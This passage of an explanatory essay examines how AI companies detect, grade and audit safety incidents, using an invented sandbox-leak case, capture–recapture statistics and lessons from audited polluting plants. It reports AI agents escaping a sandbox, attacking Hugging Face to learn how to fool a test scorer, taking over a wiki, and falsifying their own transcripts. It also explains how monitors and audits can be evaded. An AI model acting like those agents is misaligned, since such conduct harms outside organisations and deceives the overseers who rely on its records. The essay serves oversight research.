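| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

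xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar totals but scored differently on individual points. Anthropic's public policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, scored 10 for letting investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. It scored zero on two other points because it doesn't promise to acknowledge reports within a week or give feedback within three months. OpenAI scored zero on anonymous messaging and 10 on the other two. Its zero could matter in California, where a company has to update an anonymous reporter every month and so needs some way to write back.

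Google and OpenAI scored 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while Anthropic and Meta scored zero. Meta told the institute that it was developing a protocol that would ultimately send every report to its governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless Meta adds an exception, a complaint about the Chief AI Officer would go to that officer.

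Small differences in these scores mean little. The Future of Life Institute gives zero wherever it finds no information, so a low score may reflect an unpublished policy. Mistral, for example, says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. The institute's judgements also seem to have changed between editions. In late 2025 it gave OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 each for anonymous two-way messaging, but by July 2026 all three had zero. The three companies are unlikely to have all withdrawn the same feature within months of each other.

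The scores are also based on documents and don't measure whether staff trust them. None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its system works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often reporters suffer retaliation. The institute notes that other large companies, including Microsoft and Siemens, publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. It also found that Meta has a reasonable policy but is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

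The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, before OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams. Whoever is right about those dismissals, staff can become more afraid to use the written policy even if its wording stays the same. The Danes concluded that a single breach of confidentiality can damage a reporting system. The FAA says that ASRS has never had one under NASA's management.

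Even people who trust the system don't always report. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, but 33% said they had failed to report safety information or had under-reported it. In an earlier survey of pilots in Australia, 57% trusted their airline's just culture and 53% had withheld some safety information. The pilots in Europe were more trusting and fewer of them withheld information, but the two groups also differ in other ways, including the law that protects them.

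### One incident, step by step

The invented company could combine these measures in a procedure for the sandbox leak. A small incident desk would receive and grade reports. Its staff would have direct access to the logs, a budget fixed once a year and no role in launches. The deadlines below are illustrative, since no experiment shows which work best.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do | What the engineer hears |
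|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after she notices | Engineer | Files a report with the desk, with a copy to her team lead | Immediate receipt |
| 4 hours after filing | Duty grader | Assigns a provisional grade from written criteria | The grade and the reason for it |
| 48 hours | Investigator from outside the team | Finds out what the file contained | What the investigator found |
| 5 working days | Grader and a second reviewer | Confirm, raise or lower the grade | The decision and how to appeal |
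| 14 days | Reviewer with no claim on the engineers | Decides whether any emergency staff should stay | Whether the repair work will continue |
| 30 days | Incident desk | Closes the case or sets a new date | What changed, or why nothing did |

The engineer files her report on Tuesday afternoon, using a form with fields for what happened, what she doesn't know and how likely she thinks serious harm is. She attaches the network log and again writes "Contents unknown". Because she has reported within 72 hours, the company will not punish her for setting up the server badly, unless she was reckless. A later report would not carry this guarantee but would still count in her favour, so someone who has kept quiet for a week still has a reason to come forward.

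The engineer's team lead can add a comment, such as "misconfigured server, now fixed", but cannot edit her note or hold it back. The company's criteria say that any unidentified file on an outside host is at least a grade 2, so the grader gives the incident a 2 that evening and pauses the test until somebody can explain how the agent got out. The executives read the engineer's own note the same day, nine days before the launch, instead of a line in a weekly digest.

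On Thursday an investigator opens the file. If it contains only test data, the grader can propose lowering the grade from 2 to 3, but a second reviewer has to agree. Neither of them may belong to the engineer's team, the launch team, the legal department or the safety team that approved the sandbox. Both sign a written reason for the change. The original note and the earlier grade stay on the record, and everyone who was told about the grade of 2 is also told about the downgrade. The launch can then probably go ahead on time.

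If the file contains customers' passwords, the grader can raise the incident to a 1 without approval. The launch then stops, and the lawyers use the full record to decide whom to notify. The system is designed to make raising a grade easier than lowering it, because a mistaken 3 might let a dangerous model be released, which is worse than the few days' delay a mistaken 1 might cause. This also makes exaggeration easier, so any extra engineers come for only two weeks at first.

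An engineer who disagrees with a downgrade can appeal to a named member of the board's safety committee. If she is afraid to use her name, she can report and appeal through an anonymous mailbox that lets the desk write back. The desk also inspects the network logs of 20% of the teams that filed no reports that month, using the same questions for every team. These inspections make a visit from the desk weaker evidence that someone on the team has reported.

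If the desk receives 40 reports a week, each takes a grader an hour, and 10 of them also need an hour from a second reviewer and a full day of investigation, the desk needs about 130 hours a week, or between three and four people. That doesn't include inspecting teams that file no reports. If the desk has only two people, it will miss its deadlines, and staff may conclude that nobody is reading their reports. The desk also cannot grade an upload that everyone mistook for a routine software update unless a random inspection finds it.

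## Measuring how much goes unreported or is overstated

Suppose the incident desk in the invented company receives 45 reports in its first year and 70 in its second. The executives can't tell from these totals whether their models and controls have become more dangerous.

### What a count of reports contains

The number of reports depends on three things that the desk cannot see directly:

reports = (incidents × capture rate) + false reports

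Here, a false report means a report of an incident that never happened or a repeat report of an incident already counted, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 120 |
| Capture rate | 20% | 50% |
| Incidents that staff report | 40 | 60 |
| False reports | 5 | 10 |
| **Reports the desk receives** | **45** | **70** |

Incidents fell by 40%, but reports rose by more than half because staff had begun to trust the desk. The desk would also have received 70 reports if there had been 300 incidents and staff had still reported only 20% of them. An executive who sees only the bottom row can't tell whether incidents rose or fell.

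*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched posts on X for transcripts in which an AI system seemed to pursue a goal covertly against its user's wishes, or did something related. After removing duplicates, it counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. Growing public interest probably explains only part of this rise, since posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold. People may also have been using agents much more, so the rise doesn't show that the models behaved worse.

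### Checking reports against the logs

The most direct way to estimate a capture rate is to find incidents without asking staff, then check what share of them staff had reported. Inspectors did this with patients' records and found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of harmful events. An AI company can do the same with logs by picking agent runs at random, asking people outside the team to look for incidents in them, and searching the reporting desk's files for each incident they find.

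Incidents are rare, so the sample of runs has to be large. If one run in 1,000 contains an incident, 5,000 runs will yield about five, which is too few to estimate the share of incidents that staff report. A sample of 100,000 runs would yield about 100. If staff had reported 20 of those, the true share would probably be between 12% and 28%. The company can save effort by sampling more heavily from runs that contacted outside machines, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the share.

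A low capture rate doesn't show that staff hid incidents, because they may not have recognised them or the reviewers may have used a broader definition. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

The company can also look for reports that match nothing in the logs, since those reports might be inflated. But logs can have gaps. After a fault in its logging software, OpenAI warned customers that some of their audit logs might be incomplete and suggested that they use their own records as a second source. Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI says that when its security team rebuilt the package server in July 2026, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect.

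Staff who know which logs the reviewers read can run a potentially embarrassing test on a machine that keeps no logs. OpenAI made this harder after its fault by adding an alarm for sudden drops in logging. Staff have even less control over records that outsiders keep. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers studied the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and the activity could also have stopped because a training run ended on schedule.

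### Estimating what neither list caught

A log review misses incidents too. If it misses some at random, the company can use the overlap between the review and the staff's reports to estimate how many incidents neither of them caught. Suppose staff report 40 incidents, the review finds 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The review found 12 of the 40 that staff reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the others, then its 60 incidents are 30% of the total:

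40 × 60 / 12 = 200

Staff therefore reported 40 of about 200 incidents, a capture rate of 20%. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This assumption is usually false, because staff and reviewers both notice a deleted database, and both can miss a one-line upload. In the following example, the two lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but there are 440 incidents.

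| | Conspicuous incidents | Quiet incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Staff report | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Log review finds | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| On both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Estimate** | **40** | **400** | **200** |

Conspicuous incidents account for most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. The combined estimate is less than half the true number, and the real capture rate is 9%, not 20%. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately gives the right answers, but the estimate for quiet incidents depends on only two cases that appear on both lists, and a third would have lowered it to 267.

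A large overlap can be misleading, as OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents shows. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, so the formula would give a total equal to the number the monitor flagged, implying that it had missed nothing. That estimate would be right only if the incidents employees noticed were typical of the rest.

The estimate can also be too high. An engineer who assumes the software has already raised an alert may not file a report, which makes the overlap between the two lists too small. False reports also raise the estimate. If staff add ten invented incidents to their 40, it rises to 250, so somebody has to verify both lists before calculating it.

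Chance also affects the estimate when the overlap is this small. The overlap could plausibly have been 8 or 16 instead of 12, which would have made the estimate 300 or 150. Halving this uncertainty requires about four times as many shared incidents.

A team that knows about the test can improve its apparent capture rate by copying alerts from the monitoring software into its reports. If staff in the first example copy alerts for 24 more of the incidents on the review's list, their reports rise to 64 and the overlap rises to 36. The estimated total falls to 107, and their capture rate appears to be 60% when it is 32%. To prevent this, the company should close the staff's list before the review starts and search the logs in a way that staff haven't seen.

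### Grading again without knowing the team

None of this shows whether staff honestly graded the incidents they did report. To check, the company can have other people regrade a random sample of those incidents without knowing which team was involved, what grade it gave, or whether it had asked for more engineers. The invented company might get these results for one product team, on its scale from 1 (most serious) to 4.

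| When the team graded the incidents | Team's average | Blind raters' average | Team's grades were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before a launch | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 milder |
| Month before headcount decisions | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 graver |
| Rest of the year | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 milder |

A constant difference between the team's grades and the raters' could have an innocent explanation, because the team knows its own systems better and may read the criteria differently. A difference that changes around launch dates is harder to explain this way. But it could also be innocent, because people who grade in a hurry before a launch know less about each incident than raters who see the finished investigation months later.

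Raters should therefore see only what was known on the day and not know how the case ended. Anyone who knows about the Hugging Face attack will find it hard to defend the on-call staff who let OpenAI's cybersecurity test continue in June. It would be fairer to give several experienced responders the June file, mixed in with files on alerts that led to no incident, and ask which tests they would have stopped. If most of them would also have let the June test continue, the criteria would be more at fault than the on-call staff.

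Honest graders disagree, so the company needs to average over many incidents to tell whether a team's grades are biased. If a team's grade and a blind rater's typically differ by about 0.8 through honest disagreement alone, the average difference over 64 incidents is uncertain by about 0.1, and an average difference of 0.3 would be meaningful. Over 16 incidents the uncertainty is 0.2, and the same difference could easily be chance. A team with ten incidents before each launch would need several launches before the company could judge its grading.

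Staff can defeat the test by changing the description as well as the grade. A blind rater who read only "Unintended network access in some evaluation runs" would probably agree with the team lead that the leak was minor, so raters need to see the logs. A team can also stop filing the incidents it used to downgrade. The difference between its grades and the raters' would then disappear while under-reporting got worse. Only comparing the filed reports with the logs would reveal the missing incidents.

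### Scores just short of the line

Downgrading can also leave a pattern in the scores. Suppose the company's graders score each incident out of 100, and incidents that score 70 or more go to the executives. More serious incidents are rarer, so the number of incidents should fall fairly smoothly as the score rises.

| Score | Expected from a smooth decline | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 24 | 24 |
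| 60–64 | 21 | 21 |
| 65–69 | 18 | 28 |
| 70–74 | 15 | 5 |
| 75–79 | 12 | 12 |

About ten incidents that belonged just above the threshold seem to have been scored just below it. If a high score also brought extra engineers, some teams might score incidents too high instead, and the two effects could cancel out.

Scores can bunch just below the threshold for alerting executives for honest reasons. The criteria may cap scores at 69 unless customer data was involved, or graders may recheck borderline cases before alerting executives and find that many are harmless. If the company lowers the threshold from 70 to 60 and the bunching moves to just below 60, the wording of the criteria is probably not the cause. Bunching caused by careful rechecking would move too, so the company should have blind raters score the cases just below the threshold. If the raters put many of them above it, somebody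 has probably been downgrading incidents.

This test works only if the company has many incidents near the line. If it expected 15 in that band and found five, the gap is unlikely to be chance. With a tenth as many incidents, it would expect only one or two there and couldn't tell whether any were missing. The test also doesn't work on a four-grade scale without a finer underlying score, because a large number of 3s may just mean that many incidents really were grade 3.

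Staff who know that auditors look for bunching can give a serious incident a 50 instead of a 69. This removes the bunching but makes the scores less accurate. Bunching is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but its absence is only weak evidence that staff are scoring honestly.

### Searching old transcripts

AI companies have an advantage over hospitals here because they can search records of what their systems did for incidents that nobody reported. OpenAI has been doing this since the Hugging Face attack. It is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has said the work will take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI calculated that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text without a break.

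OpenAI uses AI to search its records, working back month by month, for cases where models changed websites or used passwords and other credentials. This costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) gives the same figure, but both articles' figures come from OpenAI, so the second doesn't confirm the first. At that rate, three months of searching would cost about $45 million. A company that only wanted to estimate its capture rate could search a random sample of its runs for far less, but OpenAI also has to find and warn the organisations its agents affected, and a sample would miss most of them.

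Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done during training and testing. This figure may differ from the number of incidents, because agents may have visited one organisation many times, and OpenAI says it errs on the side of notifying, even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. The number is still growing. On 29 September OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, and Bot Mutiny adds that the company expects to find more cases.

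A classifier, a program that sorts runs into suspicious and harmless ones, will miss some incidents and flag some harmless runs when it searches this much data. Suppose a billion runs contain 1,000 incidents, and the classifier catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. It will flag 900 incidents and about a million harmless runs, so the number of flags is almost useless for estimating the number of incidents. A slower, more accurate model can check the flags, but it will also reject some real incidents.

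The 100 incidents that the classifier missed are harder to find because they are hidden among almost a billion unflagged runs. Someone who read a million of those runs at random would probably find none. The company can instead plant records of known incidents among the logs and see how many the classifier flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, it probably catches about 90% of incidents like those. This test doesn't measure how well the classifier catches kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant, and it will overestimate the catch rate if the classifier's developers know which incidents to expect.

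Using similar AI models to watch agents and to search their old logs also weakens the two-list estimate. If both models overlook the same kind of behaviour, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the researchers from METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's AI services to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and warned that this could weaken the investigation.

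Missed cases also limit what Anthropic can conclude from finding no unauthorised access to Australian government systems in hundreds of millions of transcripts. If it searched 300 million transcripts with a method that never missed a case, finding none would imply, with about 95% confidence, a rate below one in 100 million. If the method caught only half the cases, that upper bound would rise to one in 50 million, and if it could not recognise them at all, the search would set no upper bound. Press accounts of the testimony do not report how many cases the search might have missed.

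The finding also covers only the records Anthropic had. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Dave Orr could not tell the Australian hearing whether customers had used Anthropic's models on government systems, citing the company's "zero data retention" policy. The policy protects customers' privacy, but it also means Anthropic cannot search their past data for incidents.

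## What outside auditors can and cannot correct

A company's incident desk can sample logs and regrade incidents, but its staff work for the executives who want the launch. An external auditor is a person or organization outside the company that checks its safety claims using non-public information. Expecting an audit can change how insiders behave even before it begins.

Suppose the team lead in the invented case values an on-time launch at 10, and would lose 100 if somebody showed that he had knowingly cut the upload from the engineer's note. If nobody compares his summary with the log, he loses nothing by cutting the upload. If an auditor compares a random 20% of closed incidents with their logs, he loses 20 on average, which is more than the launch is worth to him, so he does better to leave the upload in.

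Like the incident desk's grader, an outside auditor has no stake in the launch or the extra engineers when she judges severity, and she doesn't work for the executives. In the week before the launch, she might raise the leak's severity rating from 3 to 2. A month later, when the team lead presents the same three runs as a reason to hire two people, she can tell the executives that no agent has left the sandbox since the repair.

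### Why an auditor may keep quiet

The people under audit can reward an auditor for ignoring what she finds. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide, such as that the job was easier than the worker claims. The supervisor cannot forge proof but can pretend to have found none. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to keep it hidden.

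Inside a company, the bribe is more likely to be a favour, such as support at the next promotion. Suppose an internal auditor finds the upload, and the team lead can offer her favours worth 20 to conceal it. The company could outbid him with a bonus of 21 for each hidden incident she exposes. But severity is partly subjective, unlike the proof in Tirole's model, so the bonus would also reward her for making a harmless upload look serious.

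Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added a second auditor in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). The internal auditor is inexpensive but may collude with the manager, so the owner can sometimes use an honest but expensive external auditor, partly to deter that collusion. Suppose the internal auditor would lose 100 if an outsider exposed her, and the team lead can offer her less than 25 to hide an incident. If the outsider rechecks 25% of the cases she clears, she would lose 25 on average by hiding one, which is more than she would gain.

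But the outsider probably knows the company's systems less well than insiders do. If she spots only half of what they hide, the internal auditor's expected loss falls to 12.5, and the internal auditor again gains by taking the favour. To prevent this, the outsider would have to recheck more than 40% of the cases.

### When the audited firm hires the auditor

Kofman and Lawarrée assume that nobody can buy the external auditor. Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to doing so openly. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and most of the auditors were private firms that the plants chose and paid. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a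 plant could get a report for as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

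| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About $480 | $900 |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |
| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit** | **29%** | **About 5%** |

A back-check independently repeats a random sample of the measurements an auditor has reported. Staff from engineering colleges that had never audited these plants visited without warning and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers used the results to set auditors' fees. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

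The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne dust, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The back-checks ruled out an innocent cause for this bunching, because only 19% of their readings fell in the same range.

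Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were less likely to report compliance at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the reformed audits also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punishes, which gave plants a reason to respond to accurate reports mainly when their pollution was extreme. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly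 over.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks or paying auditors for accuracy would achieve alone. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised their timing. They also warn that the effect might fade over periods longer than two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

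### What differs at an AI company

Because a plant pollutes every day, a second auditor can check the first by taking a fresh sample from the same pipe. A sandbox leak happens once, so a second auditor can only reread the records of it, which the company keeps. There is also no legal limit to compare those records with, so two honest auditors may disagree about how to grade the leak, whereas two honest laboratories would not disagree about a dust measurement.

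Random assignment would also do less in AI auditing. More than 30 audit firms took part in the Gujarat study each year, but only a few groups can examine the most capable AI models. If five developers drew their auditors from a pool of four, each auditor would know she would soon have the same clients again. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is costly, but a long assignment gives the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

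The Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. A developer that misgrades an internal incident faces no comparable penalty, so an accurate audit might embarrass it without changing much.

Auditors in Gujarat had an incentive only to understate pollution. An AI evaluator funded by donations might also gain from an alarming finding, because donors who worry about AI are more likely to fund it. Central payment and back-checks could also restrain exaggeration, because evaluators paid a bonus for accuracy would earn less if they erred in either direction, but nobody has tested this on AI incidents.

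### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI itself commissioned the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It agreed terms on 29 July 2026 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. METR took no fee. The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

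The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they acted, reasoned, cooperated and hid what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed. The test had contributed, because perhaps 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

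The inquiry's questions did not cover what OpenAI's employees had known. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the researchers did not examine why on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the inquiry. The inquiry therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about whether people at OpenAI played down earlier warnings.

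Even on the agents, the researchers began with too little data.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | These held only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | These covered over 90% of activity on the message board |

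The researchers discovered the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board where the agents communicated and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced a quarter. After that it supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

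OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so there is no reason to think it picked the mildest. The researchers asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to proceed without it because collecting it would take time. OpenAI reversed that decision after the check showed how much was missing. An auditor who only read the transcripts she received would not have had this evidence to persuade OpenAI, and might have published a confident account that covered less than a third of the attack.

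The inquiry added a good deal to what OpenAI had disclosed. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Forlini notes that the press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

On the last visit, the researchers found that agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 of the transcripts, to show a command they had not run or an output they had not received. The falsifications were small tests aimed at the scorer, and the researchers saw no sign that agents were trying to fool people. But an earlier search for deception had missed them. Auditors who rely on logs to catch misleading reports by staff will also have to check whether the AI system has tampered with the logs.

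OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR could say in general terms whether anything important was missing, and it wrote that nothing was, apart from omissions noted in the report. METR also admits that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who takes no money can still depend on the next invitation, much as a Gujarat auditor depended on the next contract.

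METR had earlier proposed a much broader kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would also examine which training had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

People who have no contract with a company can sometimes check its account too. Hugging Face published its own report, which OpenAI could not edit, on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found that it contained code and system evidence that OpenAI's report lacked, and METR used it to confirm that the attack had ended on 13 July. But outsiders see only the part of an incident that reaches them, and the company can dispute how they interpret it, as OpenAI did when it said that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was not a security incident. An outside report can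 also stall, as Patrick Wardle's report of a ChatGPT flaw did until he contacted people he knew.

### Who will choose and pay the next auditors

By October 2026, one American state had made audits compulsory and several companies had promised to admit outsiders.

| Arrangement | Status | Who chooses and pays | Are incident records in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | Lawyers disagree |
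| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Not settled | Not settled |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Announced | Anthropic | Not settled |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers have access | Anthropic chose METR, whose policy is to take no fee | Yes, with exceptions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI was finalising contracts | OpenAI chooses; funding not announced | Not announced |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. A register could help expose bad auditors, but companies would still choose and pay the auditors who review them.

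Illinois also lets developers choose and pay their auditors, as plants in Gujarat did. Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except her fee, which may not depend on the result. But the developer can still replace her after a harsh report. Suppose an audit pays $2 million a year and the auditor expects four more years of work. If a harsh report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to replace her, she loses $4 million in expected fees.

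It is also unclear what the Illinois auditor must examine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reads the audit as covering the developer's internal controls and all its obligations under the act, including reporting critical safety incidents to the state. The auditor would then presumably have to check whether any had gone unreported. DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* read the audit as covering only the section on the developer's published safety framework. The auditor might then look at incident records only as far as the framework mentions them. The leak in the invented case would probably not count as a critical incident on either reading.

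The public will see only part of the audit's results. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The summary could mention that the developer has an incident process but omit how many incidents the developer rated less severe than they were.

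The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, only encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that nobody has settled who will fund these evaluators, what they may see, or whom they will report to.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outside auditors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon said he would too. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that Anthropic and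 Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may well do careful work, but if Anthropic is unhappy with it, Accenture could lose joint business as well as the audit fee.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in mid-October, avoids much of this. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can publish their own assessments of the company's risks, practices and incidents. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. At the lowest of Anthropic's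 three tiers, evaluators such as the biosecurity group SecureBio need the company's approval to publish.

One of the exceptions bars Anthropic's staff from sharing information under attorney–client privilege with METR. If lawyers run the investigation of a serious incident, METR could have little information about it beyond the agents' logs, even with full access to the records of minor incidents.

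OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees it had just dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. If that fear is widespread, assessors may struggle to find employees willing to explain the documents they are given.

### What each depth of access can support

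Two independent audits can justify very different conclusions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The third goes further in the same direction, and at the fourth auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

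In the case of the sandbox leak, a first-level auditor might read the team lead's summary and confirm that grade 3 fits the description. A second-level auditor could interview the engineer, read her original note and discover that someone had cut her mention of the upload. Only a fourth-level audit could support a claim that the company had kept no other leaks out of its files.

The METR and Redwood investigation is hard to place on this scale. The researchers read more raw material about one week than most auditors ever see, but OpenAI chose the week and the questions. A company could advertise how thorough such an inquiry was even though its narrow scope kept the investigators away from the people who had handled the warnings.

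Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors, which could do what the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Several of Brundage's coauthors work for METR, Transluce and other groups that evaluate AI systems, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

### Objections to outside audits

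Companies object that outside auditors could leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. They can reduce this risk by having auditors read the most sensitive files on company premises and take nothing away, and they already share comparable secrets with financial auditors and with security testers hired to break into their systems. It is harder to stop a company from using the same argument to remove an embarrassing fact. METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions partly addresses this, because readers would at least learn that the two disagree.

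A second objection is that there are too few auditors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of them. A bank also cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

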